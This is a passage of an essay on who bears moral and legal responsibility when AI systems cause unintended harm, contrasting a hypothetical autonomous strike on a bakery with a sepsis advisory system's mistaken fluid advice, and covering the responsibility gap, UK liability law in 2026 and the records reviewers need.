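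The medical error involves an advisory system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe AI Clinician, a research system that advises on fluids and on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses 48 recorded variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment. It cannot examine the patient and does not use the patient's history. Burton and colleagues warn that such a system might recommend more fluid when a clinician could see that the patient already had too much. Suppose this happens, a doctor accepts the advice, and the patient's lungs fill with fluid.

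| Role | The bakery | The sepsis patient |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Permits strikes on "confirmed" weapons stores | Advises vasopressors if blood pressure "remains low" after fluids |
| Engineer | Treats 80% probability as confirmation | Builds a system that cannot use a physical examination |
| Commander or hospital | Uses the system in a crowded district | Introduces the system on a busy ward |
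| Operator | Approves the strike after 20 seconds | Doctor accepts the advice; nurse chooses the exact dose |

The drafters are the least likely to be at fault, because they had good reason to leave room for judgement and probably expected a person to exercise it. The engineer who set the threshold at 80% decided what "confirmed" meant, but may not have known whether the army would use the system in a desert or a city. The commander knew it would be used in a city but may have assumed that the engineers had chosen a safe threshold, so the engineer and the commander can each believe that the other made the important decision.

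A commander's approval of many strikes is harder to defend than approval of one. Suppose tests show that 90% of the buildings the system flags are weapons stores. A commander who approves one strike may reasonably believe the target is genuine. But one who approves 20 should expect two mistakes on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A reviewer who considers each strike separately may find all 20 beliefs reasonable and miss the decision that most needs review, which was to accept that error rate. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) finds no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

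The operator is the easiest person to blame because the operator's name is on the approval. Bo cites a report by the magazine +972 that Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. An operator working at that pace could not have discovered the bakery. Bo also describes research on aviation accidents, in which pilots were still blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

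In the sepsis case, the doctor could have prevented the harm by examining the patient. A doctor who skipped the examination would probably fail the Bolam test. If the signs were unclear, the doctor might have a defence, because doctors still disagree about how much fluid to give. The hospital would also have to say whether it had told staff what the system could not detect. If hospitals come to rely on such systems, following their advice may become an accepted practice. Under Bolitho, a court could still demand a logical reason for following the advice, but the doctor may not be able to give one if the model is opaque.

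### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines leave a responsibility gap because "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Burton and colleagues, who quote this passage, explain the argument through two conditions for moral blame that go back to Aristotle, both of which a machine that learns from data can make harder to meet. People must have had relevant control over what happened, and they must have understood what they were doing and its likely consequences.

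In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. If a fully autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, he argued, it is unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might choose wrongly, or a commander who could not control its choice. He also argued that punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths in war.

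One reply is that ordinary war already has such a gap. Heller points out that a soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle, believing it to be an enemy tank, commits no war crime. On this view, autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they cause more deaths that nobody can be blamed for. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She adds that nobody can compare the two gaps properly, because there are no good figures on human targeting errors, and human and machine errors often cause one another.

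Bo's reply weakens Heller's comparison, but it does not show that autonomous weapons make the gap larger. A stronger reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people can be responsible for choosing to use a machine they cannot predict. Burton and colleagues note that negligent ignorance is no excuse, and the judges who convicted List said much the same about a commander who did not ask for reports. A commander who never asked how often an autonomous system mistakes shops for weapons stores could have asked.

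This reply leaves some cases in which no one may be to blame, such as when the engineers tested carefully, the commander asked the right questions and the system still failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Criminal law leaves more such cases, because a negligent commander may not have been reckless. Bo expects prosecutions to concentrate more on failures to supervise and on foreseeable risks. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Responsibility is also harder to assign when the original mistake happened in training, years before the strike. Responsible Statecraft cites the law professor Laurie Blank's term for this, "temporal accountability collapse".

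### Liability in 2026

A patient can receive compensation without anyone having committed a crime. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm that AI causes unintentionally. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement does not bind the courts. The statement starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, so a claimant must sue a person or an organisation.

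The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026), professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. A doctor could therefore face a claim for following the sepsis system or for ignoring it. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harms they could not foresee.

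Hospitals may find it harder to pass responsibility to others. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement covers non-delegable duties of care in more detail. An organisation with such a duty remains responsible for work it gives to someone else, and under English law, hospitals can owe one to their patients. The patient must still show what caused the injury, which is difficult if nobody can explain why the system recommended more fluid.

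In war, it is usually easier to identify the responsible state than a responsible individual. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that a state is always responsible for an autonomous weapon's effects, because a commander must authorise its use. If a future weapon could change its own rules of operation, the article suggests treating it like an organ of the state.

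But an act of the state may still be lawful. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, a state that tested its weapon carefully may owe the bakers' families nothing. Some lawyers have proposed making states liable for serious violations however careful they were, but states have not accepted this. A state can still choose to pay, as the United States did when it compensated the families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 without accepting legal responsibility.

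### The records a reviewer would need

Investigators found the Vincennes crew's mistakes from the ship's data tapes. A log of sensor values may be enough to reveal such errors of perception, but it does not show how anyone understood a term. Suppose the log for the bakery lists heat at 0.91, night traffic at 0.88, the probability of a weapons store at 0.84, and a threshold of 0.80. A reviewer can see from this why the program flagged the building, but not whether the people who labelled the training data counted a shop selling hunting rifles as a weapons store, or why anyone thought 80% was enough for "confirmed".

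Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies may "substitute probabilistic outputs for qualitative judgments" that the law requires. To check whether this had happened, a reviewer would need the instructions given to the labellers, the borderline cases they disagreed about, and the reasons for the threshold. The reviewer would also need to know the test results for civilian buildings, what the commander knew of those results, and what the operator saw before approving the strike. In the sepsis case, the hospital should record whether the doctor examined the patient before or after reading the advice.

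An army or hospital should also keep the exact version of the program it used, so that a reviewer can run it again with one fact changed. If the program still flags the bakery as a weapons store when the ovens are cold, but not when the vans stop coming at night, then its judgement depends more on night traffic than on heat. The result would not show whether anyone intended that, so the reviewer would still need the designers' reasons.

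Designers and commanders should write down those reasons before anything goes wrong, because people may invent better ones afterwards. Burton and colleagues warn that even clinicians' explanations of their own decisions may be rationalisations. Rendulic's explanation may have been a rationalisation too. According to Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute, documents from 1944 suggest that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The idea of devastating the whole region came from the German civil administration in Norway, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October. At the trial, the prosecutors did not ask Rendulic why he had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each area, and the judges seem to have accepted his account without question.
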